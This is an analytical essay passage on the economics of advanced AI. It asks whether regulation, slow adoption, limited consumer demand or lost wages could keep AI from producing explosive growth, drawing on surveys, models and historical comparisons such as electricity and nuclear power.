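Slower construction would not stop AI capacity from growing. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips do about 40 percent more computing per unit of energy each year. If that continued, owners who kept replacing their chips could do 29 times as much computing after ten years without extra electricity. A permanent freeze on new data centers would therefore slow the growth of the AI workforce considerably, but the workforce could still become very large.

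### Why the rules might not last

Erdil and Besiroglu expect the gains from AI to be too large for governments to refuse for long, especially if AI also brings military power. Countries and states also compete for the investment. When New York paused permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, an industry group said companies would move their investments elsewhere (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). Maine's governor vetoed a similar moratorium because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed (Associated Press, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). The same competition affects licensing. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor.

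A few holdouts could eventually undo a nearly worldwide ban. Suppose countries with 95 percent of world output kept their growth at 3 percent while the others grew 30 percent a year. The others would produce half of world output within 13 years, and world growth would then be above 16 percent. This assumes that the holdouts could obtain enough chips, energy and machinery by themselves.

Training AI also becomes cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from computer vision that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every 9 to 16 months. With the price of computation halving every 2.5 years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost between $6,000 and $350,000 in ten years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the legal limit until it covered ordinary firms and universities, and enforcing it would take more and more surveillance.

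A large AI workforce would be hard to hide even if training were cheap. On Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions, 100 million AI workers would need about 60 million H100 chips. In his Hear This Idea interview, Besiroglu noted that one company makes the lithography machines used to produce such chips and that basically one company manufactures the chips. He thinks regulation is most likely to prevent explosive growth by limiting computing, particularly if governments impose the limits before AI has clearly shown its economic value. He still considers prevention less likely than not, and expects other regulation to delay explosive growth by perhaps "multiple years."

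Erdil and Besiroglu's main historical example is England's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Besiroglu says six government departments took part, but officials left the tools for making the machines off the list of banned exports. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad, skilled workers left anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

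The comparison supports only part of the argument. England was trying to stop foreigners from using machines that its own factories used freely, and foreign governments welcomed the smugglers. The episode is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology secret for long, but it has little bearing on whether a government can restrict a technology at home when many of its citizens support the restriction.

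### Technologies that rules did hold back

Several restrictions of that kind have lasted for decades.

| Technology | Restriction | How long it has lasted | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | US regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012 | 34 years | France came to get most of its electricity from reactors, and China is still building them |
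| Supersonic flight | The US banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 | 52 years, until President Trump ordered a repeal in 2025 | Concorde flew ocean routes until 2003 |
| Genetically modified crops | EU farmers can grow only one, a type of maize approved in 1998 | More than 25 years | American farmers use modified seed on over 90 percent of corn, soybean and cotton land |
| Housing | Many US cities allow only detached houses on most residential land | Several decades | Builders put up more homes in cities with looser rules |

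In some of these cases, rules were only one of the obstacles. American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, and Concorde burned too much fuel to be cheap even where it could fly freely. European farmers lost some yield, but Europe could import modified soybeans to feed its livestock.

In reply to the nuclear example, Besiroglu argues that energy accounts for only about 5 percent of world income, while labor accounts for 65 to 70 percent. Buyers also don't use much more energy when it gets cheaper. Giving up cheap nuclear power therefore cost countries much less than giving up AI workers would. This is a good reason to expect stronger pressure against limits on AI, though the pressure would build only after people could see the gains.

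Housing is a harder example to dismiss. Looser rules would create a lot of wealth, because homes in expensive cities sell for far more than they cost to build, yet the rules have survived. Existing homeowners vote in local elections and often benefit from scarcity, while people who would move in if homes were cheaper can't vote there. Competition between cities has drawn many people to places like Texas but hasn't ended the restrictions in coastal California. Licensing has similar politics, since doctors and lawyers gain from limits on competition and each patient or client loses only a little.

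But none of these restrictions kept a technology out of every country. Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear arms control is a better model for AI than nuclear energy, because governments cooperate imperfectly on arms control and nuclear weapons have still spread. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eighty years, fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. But unrestricted AI in nine countries could be more than enough for explosive growth worldwide.

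### What political resistance would have to achieve

The American backlash has so far focused on data centers. In an NBC News exit poll in November 2026, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose one in their community, and 56 percent called data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, quote a campaigner who says the buildings represent voters' fear that AI will take their jobs, as well as their anger about energy prices.

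Voters approved about two dozen local measures to restrict or block data centers. The Associated Press's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor support stronger rules, and 12 support bans or moratoriums. Opposition crosses party lines, and Republican senator Josh Hawley has backed a nationwide moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). Most of these proposals concern electricity, water and noise. A company that paid for its own power and recycled its water could satisfy many of them and still build as many data centers as it could afford.

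Some leaders of AI companies, including Amodei, have also called for a slower pace. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors to its rivals, so voluntary restraint is hard to sustain without a law or agreement that binds competitors. In March 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. No major laboratory did, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company four months later. Even a successful pause of a year or two would mainly postpone growth unless governments used the time to agree on lasting limits.

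To keep growth ordinary, laws would have to reserve several times as many tasks for people as licensing covers today, and they would have to apply in nearly every large economy. Assuming that σ is 0.5, that growth would be 2 percent without advanced AI, and that displaced workers can change jobs, then keeping average growth below 4 percent for thirty years would require reserving about three-quarters of all tasks. Even if displaced workers couldn't change jobs, the share would have to be more than half.

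Keeping growth below the explosive threshold would be much easier. On the same assumptions, average growth would stay under 30 percent for twenty years if people still did as few as 9 percent of tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that regulation will block explosive growth at 10 to 33 percent, partly because they doubt that it could hold growth at historical rates for several decades. But rules could prevent explosive growth without holding growth that low, so their estimate seems somewhat low. Support for such rules could also increase as AI improved if people lost jobs to AI faster than they shared in its gains.

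## Slow adoption: a delay or a lower peak

Even where the law lets firms use AI freely, they may take years to use it well. The longer the whole change takes, the lower average annual growth will be. If AI took over nine-tenths of all tasks, output could rise a hundredfold. Growth would average at least 30 percent a year only if that rise took less than 18 years. Over 20 years it would average 26 percent, and over 50 years about 10 percent.

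### When a lag lowers the peak

If every industry started using AI 15 years late but then changed as quickly as it would have without the delay, growth would peak 15 years later at the same rate. The peak would be lower if industries started at different times, because only some of them would be growing quickly in any one year.

Suppose productivity in each industry rises a hundredfold over the ten years after it starts using AI, and industries start at an even pace. If the last industry starts 20 years after the first, at most half the industries are going through this rise at any moment. The table shows the highest growth rate the economy reaches, assuming workers can move between industries.

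| Years between the first and last industry to start | Peak growth if σ = 1 | Peak growth if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 58% |
| 20 | 26% | 44% |
| 40 | 12% | 30% |
| 60 | 8% | 22% |

The peak is higher at σ = 0.5 because the largest gains come last, as with task-by-task automation. With a 40-year gap, output after 20 years is 5.6 times its original level if σ is 1 and 2.6 times if σ is 0.5. Uneven adoption therefore lowers the peak in both cases, but with strong bottlenecks it does so less and delays growth more.

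Explosive growth could also occur even if some industries lag. In a simulation by Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent once AI does roughly 50 to 70 percent.

### Why firms take years

A firm that buys access to AI has to decide which work to give it, connect it to company records, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for its mistakes. Customers and managers may want a long record of good results before they trust it with anything important. In a survey by the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, the economist Daron Acemoglu said that developers first have to turn AI into applications that raise productivity, and that complex organizations then need time to adopt them.

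Firms pay most of these costs before they see the gains. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the result a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. Suppose a firm moves 10 of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI. Output and measured productivity both fall by 10 percent. The ten employees are producing a better way of working, but national accounts mostly don't count it as investment. If the same 100 employees later produce 30 percent more than they did at the start, measured productivity rises 44 percent from its low point.

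Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting this hidden investment in computer hardware and software would have put US TFP in 2017 about 16 percent above the official figure. The dip moves measured growth from the early years to the later ones, so it could make the peak look higher. It also makes early data hard to interpret, because a technology that never raises productivity can produce the same dip.

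### Electricity, computers and later technologies

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and they reached about half only around 1920. Many owners had replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, usually in a new single-story factory. Manufacturing productivity grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s.

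The economist Paul David told this story in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. Growth in American output per hour rose in the mid-1990s, from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3 percent, but fell back about ten years later. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), electricity took 40 years to absorb and computers took 20.

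Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri measured technology adoption in more than a hundred countries over two centuries. On average, electricity took nearly 50 years after its invention to reach a country, cars about 40, personal computers about 15 and the internet less than 10. They found that poor countries now get new technologies much sooner than they used to, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has widened. AI could therefore be available almost everywhere within a few years and still have little effect on output in most places.

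Slow adoption in other countries would limit world growth even if the leading country grew very quickly. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it grew by 30 percent a year while other countries grew by 3 percent, world growth would start at about 10 percent.

Matt Clancy, quoted by AEI, an American think tank, notes that growing 20 percent a year for a decade would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into ten. In their debate, Besiroglu replied that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. But those countries could copy proven methods, while the first firms to reorganize around AI have to work out new ones.

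### Whether AI will spread faster

AI needs less new equipment in the workplace than electricity did, because it reaches users as software over networks and devices they already have. Users can give it instructions in ordinary language. It can also do part of the installation, such as writing the code that connects it to a firm's records or preparing documents for regulators. AI Frontiers mentions automated compliance work as a reason AI could spread faster than earlier technologies.

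Factory owners could buy electric motors long before they knew how to redesign a factory around them. AI may suggest a better way to organize a hospital department, but managers and staff still have to agree to it, and some of them may lose their jobs or authority. If reaching agreement takes half the total adoption time, doing everything else instantly would only double the speed of adoption.

New firms could avoid the problem by organizing themselves around AI from the start and taking customers from older companies. Suppose AI-run firms begin with 1 percent of output and double their output every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent. They would produce half of all output in just under seven years. If they grew by 50 percent a year, it would take about 12 years.

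New firms have rarely grown that fast for that long. Amazon was founded in 1994, and three decades later only about 16 percent of American retail sales were online. Online shops had to build warehouses and delivery networks, which an AI-run accounting or software firm wouldn't need. AI-run firms are therefore likely to spread fastest in work done on computers and more slowly in work that needs buildings, robots or a license.

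### AI use and productivity in 2026

In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Korinek and colleagues. Larger firms were more likely to use it, so the firms using AI employed 32 percent of workers. These figures overstate AI's role, because a firm counts as a user even if it relies on AI for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI could help with about 14 percent of the economy's work, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or about 1.4 percent of all work.

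Their model can turn this into an effect on productivity. The rise in TFP is roughly

labor's share of income × share of work AI can affect × share of that work where people use it × gain in that work

where the gain is a logarithm. With labor's share at 60 percent and a gain of 0.30 to 0.45, AI would have raised TFP by about 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total. Ordinary TFP growth adds more than that in six months.

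Economists studying US data also find a small effect. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that most of the recent pickup in productivity growth began before generative AI could have caused it. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, sees signs of a productivity gain but calls them debatable and not large.

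Furman finds a clearer effect on spending. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centers has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because much of the equipment is imported. Including the effect of higher share prices brings the estimate to about 0.6 percent. If share prices fell back, much of that gain could disappear.

Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence against fast growth later. AI is involved in so little work that the figures would look much the same whether or not adoption was about to speed up.

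### What separates Anthropic's scenarios

The three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues built for Anthropic start from the same estimates for 2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. The last row of the table extends the scenarios' adoption curves beyond 2030.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
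| Share of that work where people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain in that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Years for use to rise from 10% to 90% of affected work | 19 | 9 | 6 |

Each of the last three quantities in the formula is 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Multiplied together, these increases make both AI's effect and the GDP gain about 20 times as large. Adoption therefore matters about as much as ability. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it for only 20 percent of the work it could affect, GDP would be about 12 percent higher in 2030 instead of 32 percent.

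AI Frontiers calculates that in the extreme scenario, people would adopt AI more than three times as fast as American firms adopted computers. In the modest scenario, adoption would be about as fast as it was for computers. The model leaves out robots and much of the feedback between research and automation, and including them could make growth faster. But without robots, AI can affect at most 62 percent of work, so growth from adoption alone would fade during the 2030s, once people used AI for most of that work.

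Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. The median answers imply that by 2030 people will use AI for 40 percent of the work it can do, and that GDP will gain about as much as in the substantial scenario. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

### Five conditions and a bet

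Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly, but think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They say that AI will affect growth with "long and variable lags." In their view, double-digit growth needs five conditions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
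- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

If each condition had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third. But they are not independent, because an AI that could quickly automate most jobs would probably automate much of research too. The last condition isn't strictly necessary either. If AI workers were cheap enough, investment alone could produce growth of 30 percent with no new ideas.

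Cyberattacks would have to get steadily worse to keep growth low. If they destroyed 10 percent of output every year, the economy would be 10 percent smaller but could still grow at the same rate. They could do more lasting harm by making firms afraid to connect AI to their systems, which would slow adoption.

Moll has also bet on his view, though Imas is not part of the bet. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so it would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent. A rebound from a recession would not count, because output must exceed its previous peak by 15 percent. The population figure counts only humans.

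These odds suggest that MacAskill's side puts the chance at 20 percent or more, especially because a dollar would be worth less to them in a much richer economy. But the bet covers only one country and a short period, and its threshold is half the explosive rate. If Moll wins, that will be good evidence against the fastest forecasts but weak evidence about growth in the 2040s.

### Economists who expect capable AI and modest growth

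Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (forecasters with strong records) and 401 members of the public about US growth. Respondents gave an overall forecast and another for a scenario of rapid AI progress. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 while matching their current cost and reliability, and robots can assist in any home or factory.

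| Group | Annual GDP growth in the late 2040s, overall forecast | If AI advances rapidly | Middle 80% of outcomes if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. Several also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Others cited aging populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

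The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is hard to reconcile with the scenario. It puts output in 2050 about 25 percent above their overall forecast. Under the formula for bottleneck tasks with σ at 0.5, AI could produce that gain by doing about another tenth of the economy's tasks for free. Economists also expect fewer people to work in the rapid scenario, but accounting for that raises the share only to about 13 percent. They must therefore expect firms to leave most of AI's abilities unused for 20 years, very strong bottlenecks, or serious disruption. Some respondents may also have adjusted familiar growth rates upward without working through what the scenario would mean.

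Karger and colleagues found that respondents disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it would arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary of the survey that attributes only 5.2 percent of the variance to disagreement about AI's abilities. Better AI test scores alone are therefore unlikely to settle the dispute. Evidence of how quickly firms reorganize around AI and what they gain from it would be more useful.

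### Interest rates and share prices

Investors who expected explosive growth should behave differently from investors who didn't. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term interest rates, after inflation, would be high if markets expected advanced AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. The saving rule from the discussion of AI workers can be rearranged to show this:

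return on saving = impatience + θ × growth rate of consumption

With impatience of 1 percent, θ of 1 and consumption growth of 2 percent, the return is 3 percent. In 2025, inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid about 2.5 percent, so investors showed no sign of being confident of a boom.

Bond yields are much less informative about whether investors see a modest chance of a boom. Suppose a boom would bring ten years of 20 percent growth during the next 30 years, with 2 percent growth in the other years. If investors were certain of it, the yield on a 30-year bond would be about 5.4 percentage points higher than if they expected no boom. If they saw a 50 percent chance, the yield would be 1.7 points higher. At a 20 percent chance, the break-even odds of Moll's bet, it would be only 0.6 points higher. An extra dollar matters little to people who have become rich, so the bond's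 price depends mostly on what it would be worth to investors if no boom came. Government borrowing and demand for safe assets can easily move yields by 0.6 points.

The rule also assumes that bond buyers would share in the growth. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, ordinary savers might expect no increase in their own consumption, and yields could stay low even if a boom was likely.

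High prices for AI shares are ambiguous for a similar reason. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their income. In his model, a 1 percent yearly chance of this makes the price-dividend ratio of AI shares about twice that of other shares. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline, and he says it contains minor mathematical errors, so the size of the effect is less reliable than the idea.

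Companies' spending may show what they expect. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* discusses estimates based on AI firms' investment plans, but warns that the estimates require strong assumptions about market power, the probability of a boom and the cost of expanding quickly. A company might also build data centers because it fears losing customers to a rival, even if it expects the economy to grow at an ordinary pace.

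## What people would buy, and with what income

Companies that build data centers and robot factories expect somebody to buy the output. Critics give three reasons why demand might fall short. People may already have enough of most things and no time to enjoy more. They may want things that machines can't supply, such as another person's attention or the best location in town. Or they may want the output but lose the wages that would have paid for it.

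### Limited appetites and limited hours

People want only limited amounts of particular goods. According to the US Department of Agriculture, the richest fifth of American households in 2023 had about 13 times the after-tax income of the poorest fifth but spent only about three times as much on food.

Consuming also takes time, and the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1965 that this time is part of what an activity costs. Suppose a woman values her free time at $20 an hour, and seeing a film takes two and a half hours and a $15 ticket. The film costs her $65 in all, so a free ticket would cut the cost by almost a quarter. If her income rose a hundredfold and she valued her time at $2,000 an hour, the film would cost her $5,015, and a free ticket would save her 0.3 percent. In *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970), the Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued that people respond by using more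 goods in each hour, for instance several at once.

That gets harder as incomes rise. If the same woman spends $40,000 a year and has 2,000 hours of leisure, she spends $20 per hour of leisure. After a hundredfold rise in income, she would have to spend $2,000 an hour. She could do that by chartering a private jet at about $5,000 an hour and flying more than two hours every day, but few people would want to.

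The effect of the shortage of time depends on how well goods can replace time. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between goods and time is 0.5 and the two matter equally at the start, a hundred times as many goods with the same leisure would only about double a person's well-being. Each further doubling of her spending would cut the value of an extra dollar by about three-quarters, which corresponds to a θ of 2 in the saving rule used earlier for AI workers. With that θ and the very high returns of a fully automated economy, people would still save about half their income, so even a fairly strict time limit wouldn't by itself stop growth.

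Past increases in income didn't run into such a limit. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century incomes would rise four- to eightfold and people would work about 15 hours a week. American incomes have risen roughly sevenfold, but employees still average about 34 hours. Demand kept growing even for light, the standard example of a want that can be fully satisfied. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that between 1800 and 2000 the price of light in Britain fell to about 1/3,000 of its original level, while use per person rose about 6,500-fold. Spending per person on light therefore roughly doubled, though incomes rose about 15-fold.

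Much of the extra money has gone to health care, which took about 5 percent of US GDP in 1960 and takes about 18 percent now. Robert Hall and Charles Jones explained this in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007). Each additional car or television adds less enjoyment than the last, but another year of life gives people more time to enjoy everything they have. Hall and Jones calculated that Americans would probably do best to spend more than 30 percent on health by the middle of the century.

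But these changes took generations, and under explosive growth firms would have to come up with new things to buy within a few years. The rich already consume a smaller share of their income. Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes (2004) estimated that the poorest fifth of Americans saved less than 5 percent of their income, while the richest 5 percent saved more than 40 percent. Satiation therefore seems more likely to shift output from consumption to investment than to stop growth early on.

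### Paying for another person's time

Computers play better chess than any human, but spectators still prefer to watch people play. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that customers may feel the same way about therapists and teachers. They estimate that people would value 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks only when a person does them. With σ at 0.7, the formula for bottleneck tasks gives a possible rise in output of about 2,000-fold to 22,000-fold. They put the chance that this preference blocks explosive growth below 10 percent.

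They also say that world output has grown by three or four orders of magnitude since the Industrial Revolution, despite any such preferences. That is an overstatement, because output has grown about 185-fold since 1700 by Roodman's figures.

The next table uses the same formula to show how many tasks humans would have to keep doing for average growth to stay below 30 percent. It assumes that growth without AI would be 2 percent and that displaced workers can change jobs.

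| σ | Share needed to prevent ten years of explosive growth | Share needed to prevent twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 23% |

If σ were 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu's upper figure of 10 percent would be just enough to prevent two decades of explosive growth, but not enough to prevent one decade. Their confidence depends on both their high σ and their low share.

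The share could also grow as people get richer. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending and jobs to move into what he calls the relational sector, goods and services whose value is inseparable from the person who provides them. He compares this to the move of 40 percent of American workers from farms to factories and offices. Earlier shifts of this kind seem to depend on income as well as prices. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri (2021) found that in 39 countries, rising incomes explained most of the movement of workers between farming, manufacturing and services.

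Even a weak preference for human work could come to dominate people's budgets, according to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, because machines can become very numerous while the number of workers is limited by the population. Suppose someone spends 1 percent of her income on things she values because a person made them, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between these and machine-made goods is 0.5. If machines produce a hundred times as much and the supply of human-made things stays the same, the human share of her spending rises to half. After a thousandfold increase it reaches 91 percent.

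This example affects wages more than growth. Output in it can still rise almost a hundredfold before the human services limit it, enough for more than 17 years of growth at 30 percent a year. A mild taste for human services could therefore keep people well paid without preventing explosive growth. To prevent it, the taste would have to be strong from the start or grow quickly with income.

Experiments suggest that people care who made a product and who else can have it. In a study by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, described in Fortune (2026), people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same good when they learned that a random group of others couldn't buy it. In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, this premium was much smaller when AI had helped make the product, because people saw AI-made goods as easy to reproduce. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni (2021) found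 that people prefer human to robotic labor more strongly for products that express something about the buyer.

These studies measure how much more people will pay for particular products when humans make them. They don't show how much of a household's budget would go to human work if the machine-made version cost a hundredth as much. When servants became expensive, wealthy families mostly gave up large household staffs, as Baumol noted, and bought appliances and services outside the home. Parents may feel differently about a kindergarten teacher than those families did about a laundry maid, but this hasn't been tested, because no cheap machine yet teaches as well.

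### Goods that only a few can have

Some goods are valuable because few people can have them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in 1976. A city has only one best street, and a university has a limited number of places. If everyone became ten times as rich, the same families would probably live on the best street and pay about ten times as much. The higher payments would count as housing inflation, not as growth in real output.

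If half of all spending went to positional goods in fixed supply and the supply of everything else grew by 30 percent a year, total growth would be only 15 percent. But half is a large share, given that housing makes up about 10 percent of US GDP and location explains only part of its value. When people buy existing land or old paintings, GDP includes the agent's fee but not the price. Buying positional goods also doesn't destroy purchasing power, because the seller can spend the money on something else.

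Imas and Madarasz's result implies that firms can sell new goods to people who want status, because a company can make a limited edition of almost anything. The extra value to society may be small, though, because these goods can't give everybody a higher rank than their neighbors.

### Who buys the output if wages disappear

A strong preference for human work would protect wages, which workers could spend. The purchasing-power objection assumes that AI takes most of labor's income. An economy is therefore unlikely to have both a strong preference for human work and a severe shortage of purchasing power.

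Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* starts with an island of 100 workers and 10 people who own the nets and ladders. The owners each eat ten fish and ten coconuts a day and want no more. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and still earn wages. When machines take over the groves too, the workers have no income and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most machines stand idle.

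He then puts this into numbers. Everyone buys some baseline amount and also spends a fraction of any income. With no investment, firms produce only what consumers buy, so

output = baseline consumption / (1 − average fraction of income spent)

At first workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 percent of it, while owners receive the rest and spend 20 percent of it. Together they spend 62 percent of total income. In addition, baseline consumption, which doesn't depend on income, is 38, so output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts labor's share of income to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent. People now spend 23.5 percent of their income, baseline consumption rises only to 40, and output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

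In this example, even a small fall in wages reduces output, because consumers barely respond to much lower prices. With baseline consumption at 40, output shrinks once labor's share drops below 57 percent. If baseline consumption rose by half, that threshold would fall to 33 percent, and if it doubled, to about 6 percent. The result therefore depends more on satiation than on how much income workers lose.

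The example also leaves out investment, so any income that is saved goes unspent. In a second version, Imas includes investment worth 15 percent of output. Keeping output at 100 after AI arrives would require investment to exceed 50 percent of output, which he considers unrealistic unless profitable projects become much more common. If investment stays at 15 percent, output falls to about 37.

But in the fully automated economy described earlier, savers would choose to invest half of output, because machines that can build more machines would make profitable projects much more common. Imas's model and the models of explosive growth therefore disagree more about whether investment stays profitable when consumption is weak than about consumers.

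Firms could make the problem worse even if they saw it coming. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how a firm that replaces workers ignores the sales its rivals lose as a result. Suppose a hundred firms sell to the same customers, and each can replace a $50,000 worker with a $10,000 machine. A firm that replaces one worker saves $40,000. If that worker would have spent $45,000, evenly across all the firms, the firm loses only $450 in sales. But if all hundred firms replace a worker, each loses $45,000 in sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that competing firms automate more than is good for their own profits, and that better AI makes this worse. The loss is that large only if nobody spends the money the firms save.

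Imas himself thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy. He expects wages to fall more gradually, people to find new things to want, and governments to act before output collapses. He still expects weak demand to push growth toward the lower end of current forecasts.

### A shrinking consumer market

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) applies the argument to innovation in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks. The paper argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment, which could leave too small a consumer market to reward the companies that develop AI.

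Suppose output is 100 and consumers buy 80. A product that gets 1 percent of their spending at a 20 percent profit margin earns 0.16 a year. If investment rises from 20 to 60 percent of output, consumers buy only 40, and the same product earns 0.08. Companies that expect this may decide the next round of automation isn't worth paying for.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses a model by Rungcharoenkitkul to run four scenarios up to 2060.

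| Scenario | Output growth | Labor's share of income | Natural interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% a year | Highest | Stays the same |
| Limited productivity boost | Higher by a constant amount | Higher than in the two scenarios below | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls toward zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2% | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then drops below its starting level |

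The natural interest rate is the rate at which the economy produces as much as it can without raising inflation. The BIS growth chart stops at 5 percent a year, so its scenarios stay far below explosive growth.

The example above halves consumers' share of output, but the consumer market can still grow in absolute terms. If output grew 30 percent a year after the shift, consumer purchases would return to 80 in under three years and reach 160 less than three years after that. Innovation would stop permanently only if investment kept taking a larger share of output or each new idea cost more than the last. The second condition is quite plausible, since research productivity has fallen in most of the industries economists have studied.

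The argument also depends on who pays for AI. Companies that sell chips, robots and software to other businesses earn money from investment as well as consumption. The BIS economists get different scenarios partly by changing how much innovation depends on consumer demand, and they say the strength of this link is uncertain today. Their model therefore shows how a demand bottleneck could arise, but not how likely it is.

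### How the gap could close

Economists usually reply that everything the economy sells becomes someone's income. If workers receive less, owners receive more, and they can spend or invest the money, or lend it to someone who will. If owners save too much, interest rates fall until borrowing becomes attractive. Governments can also tax owners and give the money to people who will spend it. Each of these mechanisms works only under certain conditions.

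Owners may spend too little of what they gain from AI. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes an illustrative calculation in which people spend about 1.6 cents more for each dollar that AI profits add to the value of their shares. At that rate, a $1 trillion rise in AI share values would add about $16 billion to spending, or 0.05 percent of US GDP. Workers typically spend most of an extra dollar of wages, but that isn't directly comparable with the 1.6 cents, because shares keep paying dividends in later years.

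Lower interest rates work only if the central bank can cut far enough. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy where workers spend all their wages and rich owners value wealth for its own sake. If policy doesn't respond, automation causes a slump with high unemployment, even though productivity rises. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same automation causes a boom, first in investment and later in consumption. Workers eventually gain because output grows enough to make up for their smaller share of it. If that share fell from 60 to 45 percent, output would have to rise by more than a third for total wages to increase.

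Fornaro and Wolf also find two difficulties. Automation lowers the demand for labor, so real wages have to fall to keep everyone in work. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise, and the central bank must accept more inflation. Later, owners' saving may push the natural interest rate below zero, but central banks can barely cut rates below zero because people would hold cash instead. Fornaro and Wolf recommend subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labor, which would lower firms' costs and raise workers' incomes. They don't claim that a slump is the most likely outcome.

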